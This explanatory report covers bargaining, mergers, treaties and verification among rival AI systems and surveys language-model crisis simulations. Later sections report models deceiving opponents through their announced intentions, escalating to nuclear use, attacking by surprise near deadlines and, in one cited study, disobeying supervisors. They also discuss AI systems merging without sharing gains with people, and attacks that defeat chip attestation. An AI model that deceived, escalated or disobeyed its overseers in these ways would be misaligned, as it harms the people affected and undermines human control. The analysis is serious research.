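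Parties may not want to show their code. Oesterheld notes that the owners of stock-trading programs keep them secret because one trader's gain is usually another's loss. Military systems would have another reason for secrecy, since an attacker could search their code for flaws. These risks make readable code less useful to rival states than the theory suggests, even if AI systems do much of the states' planning. Companies in one country have less need of readable code because courts can enforce their agreements. AI systems acting for themselves would benefit most from it, but they could also be harmed most if a rival used their code against them.

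### Too many stable bargains

Even AI systems that can read each other's code perfectly still have to choose which deal to make. Tennenholtz's method can stabilise any outcome that gives each side more than it would get if the other punished it, and many of these outcomes are unfair.

Suppose one side's program always cooperates, and the other side's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time but always defects if the first program does anything different. The first side averages 1.8 and the second averages 3.8. The first side would prefer an equal deal, but refusing this one would leave it with only 1. The second side could demand even more by cooperating slightly more than a third of the time, which would give the first side barely more than 1 and the second about 4.3. Between armed AI systems, the punishment could be far worse than mutual defection, so the first side would accept far worse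 terms.

Game theorists often treat it as good news that so many outcomes can be stable. Oesterheld told Filan he has very mixed feelings about this, because the outcomes include many very bad ones.

The systems may also fail to agree on any of them. If two developers each build a system that cooperates 60 per cent of the time and demands full cooperation in return, neither system meets the other's condition. Both defect and get 1 each, although each can read the other's condition. Torges raised this problem about systems with different ideas of fairness, and reading code does not solve it. Developers could avoid it by agreeing on terms beforehand. Oesterheld also suggests that it might help if programs saw less of each other's code. If each can see only how similar the other is to itself, there may be fewer stable outcomes than when they can read all the code, and in some cases seeing similarity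 adds only good ones.

### The race to commit first

An unfair demand is most likely to succeed if the side making it commits to it before the other side commits to anything. *The Commitment Races Problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) warned that AI systems might therefore rush to commit. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. If both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

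In a simple model of a standoff between two AI systems, each gets 3 if both back down and loses 10 if neither does. If only one backs down, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. A system that reads its rival's code and finds a commitment to stand firm does best to back down and take 1. It might have got 5 if it had committed before looking. If *q* is the probability it assigns to its rival committing without looking, then committing without looking gets it 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q* on average. Looking first gets it 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, assuming both sides back down when neither has committed. Committing without looking is therefore better if *q* is below about 15 per cent. Two systems that each put the probability at 10 per cent would both commit, and each would lose 10.

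Systems are under pressure to commit early, when they know least about their rivals and the consequences. Governments sometimes trap themselves similarly with public promises, but their leaders can usually back down if they are willing to look foolish, while a program that had really bound itself could not. So although binding promises could prevent wars over broken deals, they could also lead to wars over who made the first demand.

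A system could try to discourage the race to commit first with a conditional commitment. It might commit to splitting the prize equally with any system that does the same, and to refusing to give way to any that has committed to taking more. Rivals that expected this would gain nothing by committing first. But a rival that had already committed to taking more could not back down, and both would suffer. The danger is probably greatest among early systems that can commit themselves but cannot yet read one another reliably, because a commitment can't persuade a rival to back down if the rival can't see it.

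### Making failed threats less harmful

Some researchers look for ways to reduce the damage when bargaining fails. Tobias Baumann, who works on preventing large-scale suffering, proposed *surrogate goals* for AI systems that might face threats. Suppose an attacker threatens to destroy a data centre worth 100 unless a system pays 20. The system pays 70 per cent of the time, and the attacker carries out the threat whenever the system refuses. The system loses 44 on average (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100).

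Suppose the threatened system's designers make it respond to threats against a worthless file exactly as it responds to threats against the data centre. The attacker can threaten the file instead and still collect 14 on average. It may prefer to do so, since deleting a file is easier than destroying a building. When the threatened system refuses, it loses only the file, so its average loss falls from 44 to 14.

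This works only if the system responds to both threats in the same way. If it gave in less often to threats against the file, the attacker would go back to threatening the data centre. If it gave in more often, it would attract more threats. The attacker also has to believe that the system cares about the file, which is much easier if the attacker can read its code. An attacker that wanted to cause suffering for its own sake would not accept the substitute.

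Oesterheld and Conitzer developed a more general version in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). They consider parties that send representatives, such as AI systems, to bargain for them. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every party at least as well off as before, no matter how the representatives would have played.

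In the game of Chicken above, the two parties might find a way to lose only 2 each, instead of 10, when neither representative backs down. They would tell the representatives to keep bargaining as if the loss were 10. If neither representative backs down 5 per cent of the time, each party gains 0.4 on average, and the parties never have to settle who ought to back down. But they must trust the representatives to follow this instruction. If a representative acted on the real loss of 2, it would risk less by standing firm and might do so more often, which could cancel the gain.

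Such improvements still leave the problem of choosing among deals, since there may be several improvements and each side may prefer a different one. But less is at stake in the choice, because any of them leaves both sides at least as well off as bargaining without one. Like commitments to a fair split, they have to be in place before a dispute begins.

### Language models that write and read programs

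Language models can now play program games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether the models understand other players' programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' descriptive names, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

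Newer models would probably do better, but the test was much easier than what rival AI systems would face. The models had to answer one yes-or-no question about a piece of ordinary code and the simplest possible opponent. If a system missed 12 per cent of betrayals, betraying it would still be unprofitable with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but very profitable if a successful betrayal were worth 100 instead of 5.

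Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They made ten runs of ten matches each, and each match lasted ten rounds. Between matches, each agent could read its opponent's last program and write a new one. They told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

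The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and each can take the other's coins, which lowers the other's score. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents in either game, though they and the plain score-maximisers moderately exploited the cooperative agents.

The researchers also used the average scores to calculate which type would spread if successful types multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over from any starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like tit for tat are easy to write.

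That explanation also weakens the experiment as evidence for program equilibrium. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and relied on what the opponent had done in earlier rounds. The cooperation may have come mainly from repetition, which can sustain cooperation even when code isn't readable. The models had probably also read about tit for tat in training. A better test would have the agents play a single round against strangers. In an earlier experiment that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite, agents that learned by trial and error did not settle on cooperation even though they were transparent to each other.

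Duclaux and colleagues tested the effect of transparency more directly, by varying how much each program could learn about its opponent in a prisoner's dilemma. When the programs could learn more, higher levels of cooperation were stable, and more cooperation emerged as successful programs multiplied. But these programs followed explicit rules, so we can't tell from the experiment whether neural networks could learn enough about each other to cooperate in the same way.

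## Merger, treaties and enforcement

AI systems that could make binding promises could end the anarchy between them without conquest. They could set up an authority above themselves, or replace themselves with a single system that pursued all of their goals.

### Bostrom's three routes

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three ways a world that began with many powerful AI systems could later come under a singleton.

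One route to a single winner is a second technological transition. The first powerful AI systems might be roughly equal, but a later breakthrough, such as the step from human-level to superintelligent machines, would start the race again. If each such breakthrough had a 20 per cent chance of producing a single winner, the chance that at least one of five would do so is 67 per cent. One win would be enough to end the equality for good if the winner could make its rule permanent. The winner might still have to conquer the others, unless they gave in because they saw that they could not resist.

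Another route is through economies of scale. Human organisations become harder to run as they grow, because employees have their own aims and managers have to supervise them. If each layer of management wastes 10 per cent of the effort that passes through it, 48 per cent is left after seven layers. A group of copies of one AI system, all with the same goals, might waste only 1 per cent at each layer and keep 93 per cent. Bostrom called such groups superorganisms. One of them could keep growing past the size at which companies and empires tend to break up, until it had absorbed or outcompeted everyone else. The copies would have to keep the same goals after years of different work. The advantages of size would also have to continue indefinitely, or growth might stop with several large groups.

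The last route is a treaty. Rival AI systems would gain a lot by ending wars and arms races among themselves, and they might be able to build an enforcer they all trusted, which states cannot do.

A common order might not even need an enforcer. Bostrom's 2005 note on singletons describes a moral code whose followers give preferential treatment to one another. Suppose trading with a follower is worth 10 to a system that follows the code and 6 to one that does not, and following the code reduces a system's payoff by 2. Following the code is worthwhile if more than half of a system's trading partners already follow it. Below that level the code dies out, and above it the code spreads to everybody, provided followers can tell who is breaking it.

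A disaster could also make a treaty more likely. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

### How two AI systems could merge

Suppose two AI systems are contesting resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20 of that, and the stronger system would have a 60 per cent chance of winning. War is therefore worth 0.6 × 80, or 48, to the stronger system and 0.4 × 80, or 32, to the weaker. They could instead build a joint successor, give it all their resources and shut themselves down. If the successor spent 60 on the stronger system's goals and 40 on the weaker one's, both would do better than by fighting.

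A treaty that divided the resources 60 to 40 would give them the same amounts. But after a merger, neither system would remain to grow stronger and break the agreement. The successor would also not have to guard one half of itself against the other, and it could use some resources for both goals at once. If 20 of the 100 went into research that served both goals equally well, and the successor divided the other 80 in the same 60 to 40 ratio, the two systems' goals would receive 68 and 52.

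The designers would have to be careful about what "weighing the goals 60 to 40" meant. Suppose each system values every unit of resources as much as the last. A successor that added up the two systems' gains, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, would give everything to the stronger system, because each unit spent on its goals would always count for more. To get the intended division, they could give the successor two separate budgets, or have it maximise

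*a*^0.6 × *b*^0.4

where *a* and *b* are the amounts it spends on each system's goals. If *a* and *b* add up to 100, this is largest when *a* is 60 and *b* is 40.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that AI systems might well combine. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that rivals could avoid losses from competing by building one successor to represent all their goals, or by fusing their minds directly. If the systems could not judge each other's trustworthiness by inspecting each other's minds, they could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI. They say that whether one AI would end up in charge is "a hard call".

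One objection is that systems able to merge safely may not need to. If they can verify that a successor will honour a 60–40 split between their goals, they can probably also verify that each will honour a treaty. Merging would still help with events that a treaty doesn't cover, since separate systems would have to bargain again each time. But a single mistake in the successor's design could ruin both systems' goals, whereas separate systems would be unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

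### What could prevent a merger

The two systems would first have to agree on the shares. In the example, both prefer merging to war if the stronger system's share is between 48 and 68. They could still fail to agree on a share in that range, especially since they could never renegotiate. Fearon has argued that the longer a deal will last, the more reason each side has to hold out for better terms. The range can disappear if both systems are too confident of winning a war.

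States have occasionally solved this problem. When England and Scotland united their parliaments in 1707, Scotland had roughly a sixth of the population but received 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, or 8 per cent. This was a compromise that took account of how much less Scotland paid in tax. Scottish voters could still consider leaving the union in 2014, an option that two AI systems would not have after shutting themselves down in favour of a successor.

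Each system would also have to trust that the successor was built as agreed. Suppose the weaker system fears that its partner has hidden an instruction in the successor to ignore the weaker system's goals. It would get 40 from an honest merger, nothing from a dishonest one and 32 from war, so it should refuse if it thinks the chance of a trick is above 20 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not take part in such deals because they could not tell an honest design from a dishonest one. A weaker AI system might have the same trouble with a much stronger one. Merger is therefore easiest between systems of similar ability, which are also the most likely to be uncertain about who would win a war.

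The balance of power could shift before the merger is complete. If the stronger system is still gaining strength, an immediate merger removes the weaker one's reason for a preventive attack. But if the successor takes a year to build, the stronger system can demand a larger share just before it is finished. The weaker system can foresee this and may attack at the start. The two might do better by giving the successor control of 1 per cent of their resources at a time, starting with weapons, so that it can soon defend itself against either of them.

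Some goals are also hard to combine. If each system's goal requires all the resources, the successor could draw lots to decide which goal to serve. Separate rivals could do this too, but the loser might then fight. A merger removes that risk because neither original system would remain. But if one system's gain is always the other's loss, no deal can leave both better off than war would. A system that wanted to continue existing as itself would also have little interest in being replaced, however well its replacement served its other goals.

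Companies often merge, because courts enforce the terms and governments can block mergers that would reduce competition too much. Rival governments would be very unlikely to let their AI systems merge. AI systems acting for themselves are the most likely to try merging, and they would have no obvious reason to share the gains with people.

### Whether order grows out of anarchy

Some philosophers and political scientists think anarchy tends to end by itself. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people without a government who pay private agencies to protect them. When clients of two agencies quarrel, the agencies may fight. If one agency usually wins, the other's clients move to it. If each wins near its own headquarters, the agencies divide the territory between them. If they are evenly matched, they grow tired of fighting and agree on a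 judge to settle their disputes. Nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of law, although nobody set out to create a state.

Weak AI systems might similarly seek protection from strong ones, and equally strong ones might appoint a judge. Humans, however, have divided territory among several states and have not gone on to form a single one. AI systems might get closer to a single authority than states have, because distance hinders software much less than it hinders an army. But equally strong states have fought many destructive wars without giving a judge power over themselves. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

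Alexander Wendt argued in 1992 that anarchy is what states make of it, and in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) he claimed that they will eventually replace it with a world state. He thought that people and states struggle to have others recognise them as equals, and that only a world state can make this recognition secure. As weapons become more destructive, refusing to recognise others becomes more dangerous, which pushes states towards a common authority with a monopoly on organised violence. He thought historical accidents affect how soon this happens, but not whether it does.

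The part of this argument about recognition may not apply to AI systems, which would want recognition only if training had given them that desire or if it helped them get something else. The part about weapons could apply, but a more destructive war also makes it easier for rivals to find a deal that both prefer to fighting, so they may be able to live in peace without a common authority. Nuclear weapons have made war between great powers more dangerous, but those powers have not moved noticeably closer to a world state.

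Assadi treats the matter as uncertain and names three conditions that could stop competition from pushing the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination among separate powers could do the same. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore what its competitors were doing. This last condition would leave anarchy in place but make it much less dangerous.

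Assadi argues that we can be confident competition will not decide the future only if we are confident that at least one of three conditions will hold: a world government, strong coordination or a strong defence. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of no world government, a 50 per cent chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 70 per cent chance of no strong defence if the first two are missing. The chance that none of the three holds is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. To reduce it to 5 per cent with equal chances at each step, each condition would need about a 63 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones fail. The past provides little evidence about these chances, since for most of history nobody had the technology to run a world government.

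### Why inspection can be dangerous

Without a common government, states that want to limit AI need some way to check that others are complying. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is difficult because inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help an enemy to attack. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal too much for the inspected state to be safe.

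Suppose a treaty would benefit each side by 10. A side that cheats gains 30 if nobody notices and loses 20 if inspectors catch it, so inspectors must catch at least 60 per cent of cheating to deter it. Inspections this thorough would also show the other side where to strike, raising the chance of a crippling attack from 1 to 8 per cent. If such an attack would do 200 in harm, the added risk is an expected loss of 14, which is more than the treaty's benefit. Looser inspections would be safer but would not deter cheating.

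In 1999 American officials admitted that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying.

AI makes the problem worse in some ways. An inspector with full access to an AI project could learn its methods or even copy the model, whereas counting missiles does not teach an inspector how to build them. Inspectors could also find security flaws that would help an attacker break in later. If they only counted the chips in a data centre, they would not know whether the chips were being used to design medicines or weapons.

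### Chips that report their own use

One possible solution is *attestation*, in which the chips themselves report what they are doing. A chip with a secret key could sign a statement that it was running a permitted program, or that it had not taken part in a training run above an agreed size. A foreign government could check the signature without seeing the model.

Onni Aarne and James Petrie consider how rival states could come to trust such reports in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose adding a *guarantee processor* to each powerful AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could generate claims about what the chip had done and would do in the future.

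The first difficulty is that the processor's designers could build in a secret way around it. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states could design the processor together and make each other justify every choice. If they trusted each other too little for that, each bloc could build its own version, and every chip could carry both. The chip would lock if the two versions disagreed, so a secret weakness in one would be useless unless the other had it too. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the chips if they believed the two blocs were not working together. The second processor might raise the extra cost from about 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10.

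States would also have to monitor chip factories. Aarne and Petrie propose putting representatives of each major bloc on site and sending finished processors to randomly chosen laboratories for testing. They also propose taking apart a small sample, perhaps one device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. The chance would be more than 99 per cent with 5,000 altered devices, but less than 10 per cent with 100.

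Sampling therefore works best against a state that wants to train a large model in secret, because the state would need many altered chips. It works badly against a thief who wants to copy a powerful model out of a secure data centre, who might need only one altered device. A state could also cheat by making powerful chips without the processor, or by stockpiling chips that the agreement exempted. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for such projects, much as they look for secret nuclear programmes.

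Some parts of Aarne and Petrie's scheme already exist. They point to three open-source projects, OpenTitan, seL4 and Caliptra, that could supply components, and companies already sell AI chips that can attest to the software they run. But commercial designs only have to protect against ordinary criminals, while a government that owns the chips can take them to a laboratory. In October 2025 researchers described an attack, TEE.fail, that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal the attestation keys of recent Intel and AMD processors. The rest of the scheme, including the jointly trusted processor, the factory inspections and an international body to run them, was only a proposal when Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025.

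### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to much less than this. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more followed until Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and decided to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In June the historian Niall Ferguson wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that he still saw "little sign" of an arms-control agreement on AI. He called for one, comparing the situation to the nuclear arms race around 1960.

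Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round of the dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, as UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. Later that month, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

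The channel could help when an AI system causes harm that neither government intended. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

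An incident channel requires no inspections, which is probably why the two governments could agree on it so soon. But a government that had ordered the attack on the hospital would also say it was an accident. To be believed, a government reporting a real accident might have to share records of what its AI system had done, and those could reveal how the system works. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

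Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites China's state news agency, which reported that Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

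A promise to keep people involved is very hard to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and the two may differ only in a single software setting. Inspectors would have to examine the weapon's code to check that setting, and Coe and Vaynman would expect both sides to refuse that kind of access. Even with honest compliance, officers could have little control if they had only two seconds to approve each decision.

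The governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said earlier in the month that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods would be useful even without trust, because testing its own models better makes a country safer whether or not its rival does the same.

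None of this has slowed the competition. The Shenzhen meeting came only days after the United States imposed new limits on China's access to AI technology, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's results may have been close to the most the two countries can achieve. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, a larger agreement may have to wait until one side gives up hope of winning or both fear the technology more than they fear each other.

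### The danger of a strong enforcer

An authority that could make the strongest AI system keep a treaty would have to be stronger than that system, and might then be able to ignore the treaty itself. A weaker enforcer would be less dangerous, but it could act only when the strongest parties allowed it to. The United Nations Security Council has this limitation, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

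Bostrom warned that a singleton that went bad might last forever, with nobody outside it to correct it. He also thought that a good singleton need not interfere much. A superintelligent one could guarantee security and a few other basic conditions while the people and AI systems under it hardly noticed it. It could also preserve a variety of societies, so that some would flourish if others failed. But nothing would force a singleton to be this restrained.

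Whether a common enforcer is worth the risk depends partly on time. Suppose rivalry carries a 0.5 per cent chance of irreversible catastrophe each year. An enforcer would remove that risk but would have a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, which would be equally bad. Over 100 years, the enforcer is safer, because the risk from rivalry adds up to 39 per cent. But if 20 more years of work would cut the risk of tyranny to 5 per cent, it is better to wait, because the total risk would then be about 14 per cent, including the risk from rivalry during the delay. If rivalry were ten times as dangerous, it would be safer to create the enforcer now.

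Some designs would give an enforcer less power to abuse. It could be limited to a few tasks, such as detecting secret data centres, while its members kept weapons they could use against it. Chips designed to block forbidden programs could also enforce rules without an army. Aarne and Petrie discuss letting states update such rules only with the consent of several parties, and keeping a baseline set of rules as a bill of rights. But an economy that runs on AI depends on its chips as much as on its electricity, so whoever could switch them off would have great power over it. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger if one bloc builds the guarantee processors for another's chips, since the builder might hide a flaw that let it restrict those chips later.

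## How language models behave in simulated crises and in groups

Nobody has yet seen powerful AI systems deal with one another without an authority above them. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give language models imaginary countries, companies or fishing grounds to run. These models are far weaker than the systems theorists worry about, and the researchers usually assign each model's goals. But the experiments can show whether models behave as scholars expect states to, and what makes them more or less warlike.

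### The first crisis simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run one country for 14 turns. Some countries wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it. Each turn, a copy could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade talks and disarmament to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three situations, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no initial event.

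All five models built up their armed forces in every situation, although they could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2 per cent of its actions in the neutral situation, and explained one nuclear attack as a way to remove a rival's new nuclear threat, which is the reasoning behind a preventive attack.

In simulated crises, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions. The finished GPT-4 had also learned from human text, so the difference in their behaviour suggests that later training can matter a great deal.

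These models are now obsolete, but later ones have not always done better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not reduce the danger in these simulations.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear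 war.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield. The table gives the percentage of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but none ever did, even when losing. Rivals de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne describing the models as "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

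The models also used their announcements to deceive. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time while the stakes were low, but when they rose, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Its opponents could see this pattern in its record but failed to adjust. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, sometimes by attacking suddenly near the end, when its opponent had learned to expect restraint and was badly unprepared. This resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, in which players no longer have a future reputation to protect once they reach that round.

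Waltz expected states in similar positions to behave alike, but the models in Payne's simulations behaved differently from one another. In a crisis over an alliance, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of all-out nuclear attack. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same crisis for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory. Each result comes from a single game, so chance may explain part of the difference. Waltz's argument also relies on a long history of states failing, which the models lacked.

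### How much came from the rules

The figure of 20 games in 21 sounds more extreme than it is, because each game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, 96 per cent of games would include at least one. According to a LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, Payne's data show that even the most aggressive model chose battlefield nuclear strikes or worse in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

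The main criticism in the post is of how the game handled accidents. When a side chose a nuclear-level action, including a threat, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps more extreme, never a milder one. The 46 accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, which were the only two recorded for GPT-5.2. Payne reports this, but he also cites GPT-5.2 as evidence that models were willing to wage all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

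Some of the models' reasoning came straight from their instructions. Payne tested a theory that rising powers seize opportunities before they disappear. Models reasoned this way in every game about a rising power, which he counts as support for the theory. But the instructions had told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. They also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini, playing that leader, reasoned at length about how useful it was to seem unpredictable. This shows that the models can think strategically within a role, but it is weak evidence that they would have reasoned the same way without one.

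The goal a model receives may matter even more. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Two AI players led nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. They set their own aims and could write any move. They avoided war, and did so again when the researchers gave one country new battlefield nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

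League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they admit they can't say why their first two results differ from Payne's. Payne's models had goals and chose from a fixed list of actions, and either could have made them more aggressive. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one crisis, changing the goal and the list separately. Until somebody does this, it is unclear how much of the escalation comes from the models and how much from the games.

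Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' failure to de-escalate to their training text. Books on nuclear strategy contain far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on published writing therefore gets a distorted picture. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation two years earlier. Panda and Reddie conclude that we can learn about models from games between them, but very little about how human leaders would fight a nuclear war.

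Payne concedes much of this. He suggests that the models may treat small nuclear weapons as usable because Cold War strategists often did, and he wants researchers to compare models with people before using the models to study human crises. He still thinks the models' reasoning is worth studying for its own sake.

The criticism has less force when the question is how AI systems would treat each other, because a system that learned from old books to escalate would be just as dangerous to its rivals as one that learned it some other way. It matters more whether the tendency to escalate would survive different goals and further training. The large gap between the two versions of GPT-4 in 2024 suggests that it might not.

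### Asking the same question again

A much larger study shows how unstable the models' choices are. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios and varied which country the model advised and how they described the danger. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

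Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about crises. Threats were far more common. The share of answers recommending either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. These results are hard to compare with Payne's, although they look much more restrained. A 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each of 31 independent decisions would lead to at least one nuclear attack in 47 per cent of games. Payne's models were also responding to opponents who had often already escalated.

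When the researchers asked a model the same question about a crisis five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A system could reduce this variation by answering several times and following the majority. If it would threaten nuclear force in 20 per cent of its answers, following the majority of five independent answers would reduce that to about 6 per cent. This would help only if the majority answer were sensible. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in crises and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

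The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. On average they chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when the country was North Korea and 10 per cent when it was the United States. In a sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be reasonable, because countries have different strategies. But the differences make it hard to say what the models themselves are like, because a model advising North Korea may be predicting what North Korea would do. An AI system acting for itself would have no country to imitate. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

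GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time, but the only choices were to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Real governments would usually set conditions too, so the original format probably made the models look more hostile to agreements than they were.

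The study did not compare the models with people, but Payne cites an earlier experiment that did. Max Lamparth and his colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

### A simple security dilemma

Crisis games contain so much detail that it is hard to tell what drives the results. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) removes nearly all of it. In each round, two copies of a model choose whether to attack or do nothing. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, but the game ends as soon as either copy attacks. Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, running 20 games per model in each condition.

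| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who do not know when the game will end | 65% |
| Three players instead of two | 81% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |

The first result is less alarming than it seems. The game has no later round in which a victim could retaliate, so theory would also predict little restraint. In this respect the game is closer to a contest between AI systems that could destroy each other with one attack than to relations between states.

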